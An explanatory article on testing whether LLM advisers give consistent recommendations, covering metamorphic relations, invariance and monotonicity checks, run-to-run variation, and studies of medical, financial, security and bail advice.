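# Testing whether large language model advisers give consistent recommendations across combinations of inputs

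## How can advice be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

An LLM adviser is a large language model (a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text in reply) asked to recommend an action from a description of a case, such as a set of symptoms, a household's savings, a job application or a defendant's record. One way to examine such an adviser is consistency testing, in which testers write many versions of one case, collect the recommendation for each, and check whether the recommendations fit together. Testers can do this without knowing which recommendation is right, which nobody knows for much of the advice people now seek from these models.

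*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 34% of US adults said they used chatbots for health reasons. A quarter wanted to find out what was causing symptoms, and 15% wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor.

Advice of this kind rarely has one right answer, but it can be clearly wrong. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) opens with the example of a parent asking for a family car. A five-seat car would be a clear error, while either of two suitable minivans may be a reasonable trade-off.

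### A toy adviser

Suppose a health service puts an LLM on its telephone line. Callers describe their symptoms, and the model recommends "stay home", "see a clinic" or "go to emergency". Every caller in the test has had a cough for two days, and the testers vary four other facts.

| Factor | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Shortness of breath | none; on climbing stairs; at rest |
| Fever | no; yes |
| Age | 30; 75 |
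| First name | Emma; Lucy |

A factor is a fact that the test varies, and its levels are the values it takes. A cell is a combination of one level from each factor, so this test has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 cells. A vignette is a short written case that describes a cell: "Emma is 30 and has had a cough for two days. She has no fever. She gets short of breath when she climbs stairs. What should she do?" The testers change only the chosen facts and keep the rest of the wording fixed, so if two vignettes get different recommendations, the cause is either the changed facts or chance.

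We can treat the adviser as a function *f* from the facts of a case to a recommendation. For the vignette above, *f*(on stairs, no fever, 30, Emma) might be "see a clinic". The three recommendations are ordered by urgency, from "stay home" up to "go to emergency", and some of the checks below use this order.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that software and hardware can cause this variation even when the model always selects the most probable next word. In a simulation in *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a model wrote financial advice, and a second call to the model turned that advice into numbers. Repeating the second step on the same advice added some randomness, but most of the variation came from the model writing new advice in response to an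 unchanged prompt. Testers therefore put each vignette to the model several times and compare the most frequent answers, or the share of each answer, before they attribute a difference to the changed facts.

### The oracle problem

To decide whether the toy adviser got Emma's case right, a tester needs something to compare its answer with, which software engineers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle may be a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a person who judges the output. The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a system when the tester has no source for the correct output.

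The health service could ask doctors to label the 24 vignettes, and it probably should. But doctors may disagree on the borderline cells, and a real service faces far more than 24. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that LLM failures can be so sparse, and so sensitive to phrasing, that real confidence often requires tests on millions of inputs, which is too many to label by hand.

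Waiting for the outcome does not always help either. If Emma goes to emergency and recovers, nobody learns what would have happened had she stayed at home. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the same problem in law, where if a court jails a suspect, nobody can verify a prediction that the suspect would reoffend.

### When the rules were on paper

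This was less of a problem for expert systems, an earlier generation of computer advisers, because their builders wrote the knowledge down as if-then rules with help from specialists. ONCOCIN, built at Stanford, advised physicians on chemotherapy. One of its rules set a drug dose at 75% of the previous dose if the patient was starting the first cycle after an aborted one and the blood counts did not call for a reduction.

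*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked such rules without running any consultations. The program gathered all the rules that determined the same quantity, listed every combination of values for the conditions in those rules, and noted which rules applied to each combination. The paper's worked example, the dose of one drug within one course of chemotherapy, had three conditions with two values each, giving eight combinations, or cells. In one cell, two rules conflicted because they prescribed different doses. In another, two rules prescribed the same dose and one was redundant. Two cells had no rule.

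An expert still had to review the checker's reports. Suwa and colleagues write that only a conflict is certain to be a true error, and the program once reported a missing rule for a combination of values that had no medical meaning. The later CHECK program, described in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985), also looked for circular chains of rules and for clauses that no chain of reasoning could reach. In *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987), Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues applied CHECK to a wide variety of knowledge bases and reported that it helped to find gaps that both the engineer and the expert had overlooked.

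Some contradictions appear only when rules combine. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025), which applies this kind of verification to models of ethical decisions in medicine, gives a small example. One rule derives C from A and B, a second derives E from C and D, and a third derives "not E" from A, B and D. No two of these rules appear to conflict, but whenever A, B and D are all true, the three rules together yield both E and "not E".

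The triage service could be an expert system with two rules, "if the caller is short of breath at rest, send them to emergency" and "if the caller is under 40 and has no fever, tell them to stay home". Anyone who reads them can see that they conflict for a 30-year-old without fever who is short of breath at rest, and that neither covers a 75-year-old with a fever who is short of breath only on the stairs.

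A language model has no such list to read, because whatever determines its advice lies in billions of numerical parameters. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute. Citing earlier research, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) note in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* that a model's explanation may not reflect the factors that drove its answer. The tester therefore has only the answers to work with, and can compare them.

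### Checking relations between answers

Fluri and colleagues give the comparison a general form. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be inputs, and let P be a relation that people can verify among them. Let Q be a relation that must hold among the correct outputs whenever P holds among the inputs. The model *f* is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(*f*(x₁), *f*(x₂), …).

Their example is a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win, so whatever the true chance of winning, the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the tester cannot tell which.

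The triage case works the same way. Let x₁ be Emma short of breath on the stairs and x₂ be Emma short of breath at rest, with all else equal. Here Q requires the correct recommendation for x₂ to be at least as urgent as the correct one for x₁. Suppose the adviser answers "see a clinic" for x₁ and "stay home" for x₂. These answers violate Q, so at least one of them is wrong, and the tester can tell this without asking a doctor about either answer.

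This argument rests on an assumption that Fluri and colleagues state: every input has a correct output, even if nobody knows it. That assumption may not hold for advice. If "stay home" and "see a clinic" are both defensible for a mild cough, the adviser can give one to Emma and the other to Lucy without advising either of them badly. The different answers then show only that the name or chance determined the recommendation.

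Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed this method for ordinary software in *Metamorphic Testing*, partly because they thought testers were wasting passed tests, which could be used to create new ones. For example, it is hard to confirm that a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can swap the start and end points and compare the results. Chen and colleagues planted a fault in such a program that made it overwrite a stored distance with the newest one instead of keeping the smaller. The program returned a plausible distance of 34 for one route, but the reversed query and queries for two legs of the route together exposed the fault.

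A metamorphic relation specifies how outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a given way. Fluri and colleagues present their framework as an instance of metamorphic testing, with P as the relation between inputs and Q as the relation between outputs. Zheng and colleagues call the original vignette the source input and the altered one the follow-up input. Barr and colleagues class metamorphic testing as a way to build a partial oracle, which can be used to judge outputs for only some inputs. A tester can state a relation once and then apply it to any number of generated cases.

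Consistent advice can still be wrong, as *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) cautions. A triage service that sent every caller home would always treat Emma and Lucy the same, but it would endanger some callers. A high rate of correct answers doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a gap between accuracy and consistency when leading models answer logically equivalent questions.

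### Invariance, monotonicity and non-contradiction

Most checks on advice belong to one of three families, which differ in what the tester changes and what should follow.

Invariance means that the recommendation does not change when only irrelevant features of the input change. If the adviser sends Emma to a clinic, it should also send Lucy there when their vignettes differ only in the name. Even very strong systems fail such checks. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored chess positions in ways that cannot affect the outcome, and gave them to the engine Leela Chess Zero, which plays far above human level. Its evaluations of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), in 0.6% of 200,000 positions.

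Monotonicity means that making a case worse in a relevant respect never makes the recommendation milder. The pair in which Emma's breathing gets worse and the advice drops from "see a clinic" to "stay home" breaks this rule. An adviser that gives the same answer to both cases still passes the check. When Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, make bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect with more crimes on the record.

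Recommendations satisfy non-contradiction when the answers to separate questions can all be followed or believed at once. The test keeps the facts the same and changes the question. Suppose a caller asks on Saturday whether Emma should go to the emergency department tonight, and the model answers yes. In a fresh conversation with the same facts, the caller asks whether Emma can safely wait for the clinic to open on Monday, and the model again answers yes. Either answer might be sound, but Emma cannot act on both. The World Cup forecasts fail in the same way, because the two answers about one tournament cannot both be right.

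With 24 cells, the testers can make every comparison. Real cases have too many facts for that, so testers must use experimental design to choose which cells to test.

### Hard and soft relations

A hard relation must hold for any correct adviser, whereas a soft relation usually holds but has legitimate exceptions. One of the hardest medical relations is that worse breathlessness never calls for milder advice. The relation between fever and urgency is softer, because although fever normally makes a case more serious, in a caller who is short of breath on the stairs it could also point to an ordinary infection rather than a blood clot in the lung. A careful adviser might then reasonably lower the urgency. Changing the caller's name from Emma to Lucy is medically irrelevant, but changing it to David also changes the caller's apparent sex, which affects how likely some illnesses are.

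Fluri and colleagues mainly used hard relations, so that every violation would be a real fault, and accepted that they might find fewer faults as a result. Soft relations cover more cases but produce false alarms. Terragni describes the largest trial of this trade-off. His group collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from the research literature, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2. The expected relation failed in 18% of comparisons on average, and in as many as 80% for some relations. The group then examined 937 violations by hand and judged only about 62% of them to be genuine. In the others, for instance, a paraphrase had shifted the meaning, or two differently worded outputs were both acceptable. If that sample was typical, genuine violations occurred in about 11% of comparisons. Those models are now several generations old,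 and the false alarms deserve more attention today than the average violation rate. If newer models make fewer real errors while the relations stay the same, false alarms will make up a larger share of reported violations.

Vardi and Sedoc use the distinction to grade single recommendations between two options. They first repeat the original prompt, then alter it in ways that preserve the decision, such as listing the options in another order. If the preference flips at either stage, they treat the recommendation as unsupported. Next, they make the case more specific by adding detail. In the triage example, the vignette might now mention that Emma recently had surgery. If the advice changes at this point, they don't count the change as a fault, but treat the original recommendation as conditional on facts that the caller had not given. Finally, they test broader or related cases to see how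 far the preference extends.

The grading scheme was tested on 40 prompts whose proper grades experts had assigned or validated. For all six models tested, the scheme's average grade never fell as the experts' grade rose, and the trend was statistically significant for five. On another 100 prompts, independent human judges agreed more with recommendations that had higher grades. These results are evidence that the scheme separates fragile advice from robust advice, although people can agree with a bad recommendation too.

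## Does the advice stay the same when nothing relevant changes?

A tester may get different advice even without changing the prompt. Suppose the triage adviser gets Emma's vignette many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and answers "see a clinic" 90% of the time and "stay home" the other 10%. In a random pair of these answers, the first is "clinic" and the second "home" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The reverse order is equally likely, so the answers differ in 18% of pairs, even though the adviser gives one answer far more often than the other.

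Differences between answers to an identical prompt are run-to-run variation. If the adviser gives its recommendations with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the share of pairs of answers that differ is 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …). For an adviser that splits its answers 80%, 15% and 5% among the three triage recommendations, about a third of pairs differ.

Testers can reduce this variation by asking five times and keeping the majority answer. In Emma's case the majority is "stay home" only if that answer comes up at least three times, which has probability

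10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

Two such majorities differ with probability 2 × 0.0086 × 0.9914, or about 1.7%. Taking majorities requires five times as many calls to the model, and it helps least when the adviser is most undecided. If the adviser splits 60 to 40, single answers disagree in 48% of pairs, and majorities of five still disagree in 43%.

### A baseline for every comparison

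Suppose the testers now change Emma's name to Lucy, ask once about each woman, and find that 20% of such pairs get different recommendations. The name change probably had very little effect, because 18% of the pairs would have differed anyway. Reporting the 20% without this baseline would make the name seem responsible for differences that are mostly due to chance.

Subtracting the baseline can make a real difference look small. Suppose the name matters, and the adviser recommends the clinic to Emma 90% of the time and to Lucy 80% of the time. An answer about Emma and an answer about Lucy then differ in 26% of pairs. Two answers about Emma differ in 18% of pairs and two about Lucy in 32%, so the average baseline is 25%. The ten-point gap in recommendations therefore adds only one percentage point of disagreement above the baseline. This excess is always the square of the gap, here 0.1² =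 0.01. Comparing majority answers would usually miss the gap altogether, because both women mostly get "see a clinic".

Comparing the shares directly, 90% against 80%, is better, but it takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the testers need about 200 answers to each vignette.

Some testers try to remove the variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. If the odds between two candidate words are 3 to 2 at a temperature of 1, they become 9 to 4 at 0.5, and at zero the model always picks the more likely word. A temperature of zero removes the deliberate randomness but not the variation from hardware and software. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, add that some models still choose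 at random between words with equal scores. Other models, such as GPT-5.2, the main model in *AI Financial Advice*, don't let users set the temperature to zero.

Setting the temperature to zero also does not make the adviser more certain. An adviser with a 55% chance of recommending the clinic may now recommend it every time, until a stray comma changes the recommendation. People who use a chatbot get its default temperature, so a test at zero may not reflect the advice they receive.

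### Reading a recommendation out of free text

The triage adviser picks one of three phrases, but a chatbot usually writes several paragraphs, so testers have to decide what each answer recommends before they can compare them. They can avoid this by asking for a number or a multiple-choice answer, though that may change the advice. *AI Financial Advice* reports that the share of GPT-5.2's recommended saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell from 31% to about 19% when the model was asked for figures directly and given the client's full financial details.

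In their main method, GPT-5.2 wrote freely and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the text into dollar amounts using fixed rules. One simulated client was 26 and had $62,223 available after tax. GPT-5.2 advised an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses and automatic investing of, for example, 15–25% of gross pay. GPT-5 Mini converted this into $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for bonds and similar safe holdings, and $12,445 for diversified stock funds, though other figures would also have fit the text.

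To find out how much of the variation came from this second step, the team ran each survey respondent's prompt through both steps five times, and separately translated one fixed piece of written advice five times. With both steps repeated, the median standard deviation was $3,220 for recommended yearly spending and 6.5 percentage points for the share of wealth in stocks. With only the translation repeated, it was $335 and 1.6 points. The variances of independent sources add, so translation accounts for roughly 1% of the variance in spending and 6% of the variance in the stock share, and the adviser accounts for the rest. A standard deviation of 6.5 points also means that the difference between two answers to the same client has a standard deviation of about 9 points.

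When advice can't be reduced to a number, testers can compare meanings by checking whether one answer entails another, that is, whether anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* on 270 requests for digital security and privacy advice that real users had typed into chatbots. They put each request to five models ten times at default settings. Three LLMs graded every answer against a checklist for that request and extracted the sentences relevant to each item, so that the comparison ignored padding.

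Ten answers make 45 pairs. For each pair, a small model trained to recognise entailment scored how strongly the extracted sentences entailed each other. Kim and colleagues counted a request as consistently answered if the average score exceeded 0.5. They also tried measures of textual similarity, but entailment agreed best with their own judgement on 50 pairs they read. Similarity is a poor guide to contradiction because "go to emergency tonight" and "do not go to emergency tonight" share nearly all their words.

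| Model | Requests answered consistently | Mean quality (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT 5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

Llama 4 ranked first for consistency but last for quality. Vague answers are less likely to contradict each other, which might explain part of this result. The three commercial models could also search the web, so they may have found different pages on different runs.

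The threshold of 0.5 is also lenient. Suppose seven of ten answers give one recommendation and three give the opposite. Of the 45 pairs of answers, 24 agree and 21 conflict. If agreeing pairs score 1 and conflicting pairs score 0, the average is 0.53 and the request counts as consistently answered. The percentages in the table are therefore compatible with a good deal of contradictory advice.

Some of the conflicting answers scored well on the checklist. Claude 4.7 was asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, makes a site safe. In one run it wrote that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check of the site's domain, and in another it wrote that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10. Gemini 3.1 gave the same default file permissions for Linux in two runs, but recommended stricter settings for private data in only one of them. A user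 who got the answer without that recommendation might have left private files less protected.

### Rewording and typing errors

Once testers know how much an adviser's answers vary when it is given the same input repeatedly, they can test invariance by changing details that should not matter. The largest trial, which used 36 metamorphic relations, covered four tasks: answering questions from a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. None of these tasks involves giving advice, but any adviser will encounter the same alterations.

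The failure rate averaged 18%, but ranged from almost nothing to 80% across relations. Cho and colleagues also included a relation in which they changed nothing and expected the same answer, and it failed in 10% of comparisons.

| Change to the input | Comparisons that failed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| Capital letters | 10% |
| Unrelated sentence added at the end | 11% |
| Extra spaces | 12% |
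| Paraphrase | 17% |
| Synonyms | 19% |
| Misspelled words | 20% |
| Keyboard mistakes | 21% |

On these figures, capital letters and an unrelated sentence made almost no difference beyond the models' ordinary variation, but misspellings roughly doubled the failures. The comparison is rough because the mix of the four tasks varied between relations. The unchanged inputs came more often from the two tasks with the highest failure rates, so their failure rate would probably be below 10% if the mix were the same.

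*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a companion paper about the testing software, describes one failure. The tool gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that the area where a glacier forms is a cirque, and asked what geological features glaciers form. It instructed the model to use only the supplied text and to write "unknown" if the text didn't contain the answer. GPT-4o correctly wrote "unknown". After the tool added some spaces, the model answered "cirque".

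Many other failures were false alarms, with rates from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a flawed alteration. For example, one misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and a model can't reasonably be expected to recover that word. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the similarity score failed to match two answers that both meant "unknown". When the task was to name a relationship, 24% arose because several answers were right, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I.

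Repeating the tests reduces false alarms less than one might hope. Cho and colleagues took the 99,099 comparisons that had failed and ran each nine more times. They found that 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, but 38% of the original failures occurred in five or fewer of the ten runs.

More surprisingly, failing every time was not a sign of a genuine fault. Among the failures examined by hand, 21% of the genuine ones recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad alteration. A badly garbled question stays garbled in every run, so repeating the test can rule out chance failures, but someone has to read the cases to discover that the relation was wrong.

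Unlike most tests of advice, the trial had correct answers for the original inputs. In about 27% of comparisons, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong.

### Tone, typing and stated gender

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in medical messages, which are closer to Emma's case. It uses 61 cancer cases with patient questions, written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. It alters each in nine ways without changing the clinical facts: swapping or removing the patient's gender; making the tone uncertain or colourful; adding exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces; and putting the text entirely in lower case or in capitals.

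GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each version three times. A small model then extracted three yes-or-no recommendations from each answer: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or receive a clinical resource such as a test. Gourabathina and colleagues counted how often an altered message got a different recommendation from the original. They then subtracted how often the original message got a different recommendation when they asked again.

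All nine alterations changed the advice about managing at home more often than asking the same question again did. The difference ranged from 5.4 percentage points for capitals to 12.9 for colourful language. The other two recommendations were less affected. Extra spaces, for example, added 6.4 points of disagreement about managing at home but only 0.9 about visiting a clinician and 0.3 about clinical resources.

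After an alteration, the models were also about 5 points more likely to switch a patient to managing at home, and about 4 points more likely to do so wrongly, judged by clinicians' answers. Overall accuracy did not change, so a tester who looked only at the average score would have missed this shift toward home management. After extra spaces were added, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

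Part of the excess may come from answers becoming more variable, even when the most common recommendation stays the same. The baseline covers only the original wording, so an alteration that makes a model less sure of its answer also raises the count. In the earlier example, an answer about Emma differed from one about Lucy 8 points more often than two answers about Emma differed from each other, although both women mostly got the same recommendation. The four models are also several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models.

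A stated fact can have a similar effect. In *AI Financial Advice*, 83% of the survey prompts did not reveal the writer's gender. The team randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to these prompts. With the rest of the prompt the same, the female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points in a single year's advice. Labels for race left the recommendations essentially unchanged.

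That effect is about a twelfth of the 6.5-point run-to-run standard deviation. A tester with only one prompt would need roughly 2,300 answers under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The team could measure it because they simulated 1,000 people through every year of their working lives. A client who compared notes with a friend would not notice such a small effect among the ordinary variation, but across millions of clients it would tilt women's portfolios away from stocks.

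### Confirming that a change is irrelevant

A changed recommendation counts against the adviser only if the altered fact was irrelevant, and testers have to establish that separately. The simplest precaution is to drop the cases in which the fact could matter. Before swapping patients' gender, Gourabathina and colleagues removed 39 of 100 cancer cases and 28 of 175 Reddit posts because gender could matter in them, as it does in ovarian or prostate cancer.

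They also found that colourful language lengthened the messages by 10% to 15%. A longer, more dramatic account of a symptom might reasonably suggest that the symptom is worse, and the model that rewrote the messages might have added a detail. Those explanations are much less plausible for typing errors, spaces, exclamation marks and capitals, which still changed the advice about managing at home by 5 to 7 points more than asking again did. This is stronger evidence of a fault than the larger figure for colourful language.

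The stated gender of a financial client is harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Women live longer on average, so a planner could justify some difference between men's and women's retirement portfolios. Invariance to gender is therefore a soft relation, meaning that testers should look for an explanation before treating a violation as an error.

Checking alterations in advance takes work, so some testers check only the failures. Cho and colleagues sampled three violations for each combination of model, task and relation and read the inputs and outputs side by side. The triage service could also show both versions of a vignette to doctors who have not seen the adviser's answers. If the doctors would act differently on the two versions, the testers should drop the pair.

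### Are newer models steadier?

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of stability on recent models. Each model chose between a sure amount, from 5 to 15 tokens, and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount at which a model is indifferent is its certainty equivalent. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a certainty equivalent well below 10 indicates caution.

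They offered each sure amount 50 times, then varied things that should not affect a real preference. They reversed the order of the options, changed the answer format, and showed the eleven sure amounts either together or separately. For the most recent models, they also reworded the prompt in 37 ways and tested 31 additional sentences, including one stating that a financial adviser would review the answer.

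Variation between runs and between versions of the prompt both fell across five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with a few exceptions among the smaller models. Larger models' answers also varied less than smaller models' answers, and those of three of the four frontier models hardly changed. The first row of the table gives the standard deviation, in tokens, when the prompt stayed the same. The other rows give the largest shift in the certainty equivalent, leaving out the most variable fifth of the rewordings and of the added sentences.

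| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (same prompt) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Rewording | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Added sentence | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Option order | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 was the least stable model. Its figures were the highest, and higher figures here mean more variation, although the paper's text describes it as more stable than the others. Reversing the two options moved its switching point by almost a full token.

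Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they increasingly work out the expected value and choose the larger number. A calculation gives the same result whatever the wording of the question. As the full-size OpenAI models became steadier, their certainty equivalents also rose, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues treat 9.49 as fully neutral because the sure amounts increase in steps of one token. Older models also came closer to neutral when they saw all the amounts together or reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

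This evidence is suggestive, though the two trends could have a common cause, such as better training. The gamble also has an easy numerical solution, which most requests for advice do not. The same paper therefore includes realistic cases in which models were cautious and did not simply maximise expected value. Some of these cases stated a fixed consequence, such as a bridge closing if a quantity fell below a threshold. In those cases, rewording moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale.

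In other cases the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and the prompt did not make clear how much caution was appropriate. Three of these cases moved by 0.15 to 0.24. The paper's tentative explanation is that a model is steady when the case lets it settle on one rule, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value. A triage adviser may be able to settle on one rule for a caller who is short of breath at rest, but probably not for Emma, who is short of breath only on the stairs. A model's steadiness on gambles is therefore weak evidence that it would advise her the same way twice.

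## Does the advice move the right way when a case gets better or worse?

An adviser that gives Emma the same answer every time may still respond wrongly when her symptoms change. Monotonicity checks change facts that should affect the advice and flag any advice that becomes milder as a case gets worse.

If two vignettes differ only in breathlessness, and level b is worse than level a, then *f*(b) ≥ *f*(a) should hold, where *f* is the urgency of the advice. When cases differ in several facts at once, testers can compare them by dominance. Case B dominates case A if B is at least as severe as A in every respect and more severe in at least one. A monotone adviser never gives less urgent advice for B than for A.

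Many pairs of cases have no such order. One caller has a high fever and breathes normally, while another has no fever and is mildly short of breath. Each is worse off in one respect, so ranking them requires a judgement about how to weigh fever against breathlessness. A tester who made that judgement would be testing whether the adviser's recommendations match it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) avoids the problem by raising only one quantity at a time, because people disagree about how to weigh different kinds of harm against each other.

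Dominance becomes rarer as cases include more facts. With two factors of three levels each, one cell dominates the other in 75% of pairs. That falls to 26% with five such factors and about 3% with ten, so testers usually build dominating pairs on purpose.

### Counting violations

Suppose the triage service varies only fever and breathlessness and gets the recommendations below, where 0 means "stay home", 1 "see a clinic" and 2 "go to emergency".

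| Breathlessness | No fever | Moderate fever | High fever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mild | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Severe | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The nine cells make 36 pairs, of which 27 are comparable and nine are trade-offs. Two of the 27 fail, and both involve the middle cell. The advice for a caller with a moderate fever is to go to a clinic, but for one who is also mildly short of breath, it is to stay home. The advice also changes from going to a clinic to staying home when a moderate fever is added to mild breathlessness.

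The share of comparable pairs that fail is 2 in 27, or 7%. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) calls this measure ranking loss and uses it to check whether an LLM judge's agreement rate rises with its confidence. Ranking loss is 0 for a perfect order and about 0.5 for a random one.

Testers can also compare only neighbouring cells, which differ by one step in one factor. Two of the 12 neighbouring pairs fail (17%). Checking these pairs is enough to show whether the table contains any violation, because if the advice is milder after a series of worsening steps, it must have become milder at one of them.

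The last measure is the smallest number of cells that must change to make the table monotone. Here it is one cell in nine, because changing the middle 0 to 1 fixes both failures. If the correct recommendations are monotone, at least this many of the adviser's answers are wrong. The measure doesn't identify which ones. If all three callers should stay home, the middle answer is right and the two 1s are wrong.

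These measures can disagree sharply. In the second row below, the middle cell is corrected to 1, and the adviser sends home the caller with severe breathlessness and a high fever. In the third row, cases get worse over ten levels on a single scale, and the adviser recommends emergency care for the first five levels and home for the last five.

| Recommendations | Comparable pairs that fail | Neighbouring pairs that fail | Cells to change |
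| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table above | 2 of 27 (7%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Fault in the worst cell | 7 of 27 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Ten levels, reversed halfway | 25 of 45 (56%) | 1 of 9 (11%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

Judged by neighbouring pairs, the third adviser looks like the best of the three, although it sends home everyone who is seriously ill. Only the share of comparable pairs separates the first two rows, because it compares the worst cell with every other cell. None of the measures records how far the advice fell, so a drop from "emergency" to "stay home" counts the same as a drop from "clinic" to "stay home".

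### Reversals that happen by chance

Run-to-run variation can produce a violation even if the adviser is more likely to recommend care for worse cases. Suppose it recommends the clinic 60% of the time for a mild case and 80% of the time for a worse one, and otherwise recommends staying home. If testers ask once about each case, there is a 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% chance that it recommends the clinic for the mild case and staying home for the worse one.

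The remedy is to present each case many times and compare how often the adviser gives each recommendation. With three recommendations, neither the share of "emergency" nor the combined share of "clinic" and "emergency" should fall as the case gets worse. Comparing average urgency is not enough. If home, clinic and emergency are scored 0, 1 and 2, an adviser that always sends the mild case to the clinic averages 1. If it sends the worse case to emergency 60% of the time and home 40% of the time, its average rises to 1.2, even though the combined share of "clinic" and "emergency" falls from 100% to 60%.

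Estimated shares are also noisy. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) has models compare each of seven graded statements with one fixed statement, twenty times each. Its main criterion is that no higher-graded statement may win less often than a lower-graded one. But if two neighbouring statements have true win rates of 50% and 55%, twenty comparisons each will put them in the wrong order about 30% of the time. The paper therefore adds two less strict measures. Isotonic R² measures how closely the win rates follow the best-fitting curve that never falls, and the Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks the individual comparisons for an upward trend. A model can do well on both and still fail the main criterion because of a few small reversals.

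A tolerance is another option. For models that predict a patient's risk as a number, *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) writes the relation as

*f*(φ(x)) ≥ *f*(x) − ε,

where φ makes the case worse, for example by adding ten years to the patient's age, and ε is the largest drop that the tester will overlook.

### Bail decisions in 2023

For their bail experiment, Fluri and colleagues used the records of 1,560 real suspects. The news organisation ProPublica had collected these records to investigate COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending. In each prompt, the researchers gave the suspect's age, sex, current charge, prior convictions and juvenile charges, and asked whether the suspect should be released on bail.

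For each suspect, Fluri and colleagues wrote five milder records and five worse ones. In each, they changed one or two randomly chosen items in the same direction, by adding or removing past offences or by switching the current charge between a felony and a misdemeanour. No record was therefore milder than the original on one item and worse on another.

With the temperature at zero, GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions moved the wrong way for 78 suspects, or 5%. Most of these violations involved the model answering that it was undecided. For example, a move from "no" to "undecided" on a worse record counted as a violation. The answer flipped completely in only ten cases. Seven suspects would have lost bail with a milder record, and three would have gained it with a worse one. At a temperature of 0.5, there were 21 violations, including two complete flips.

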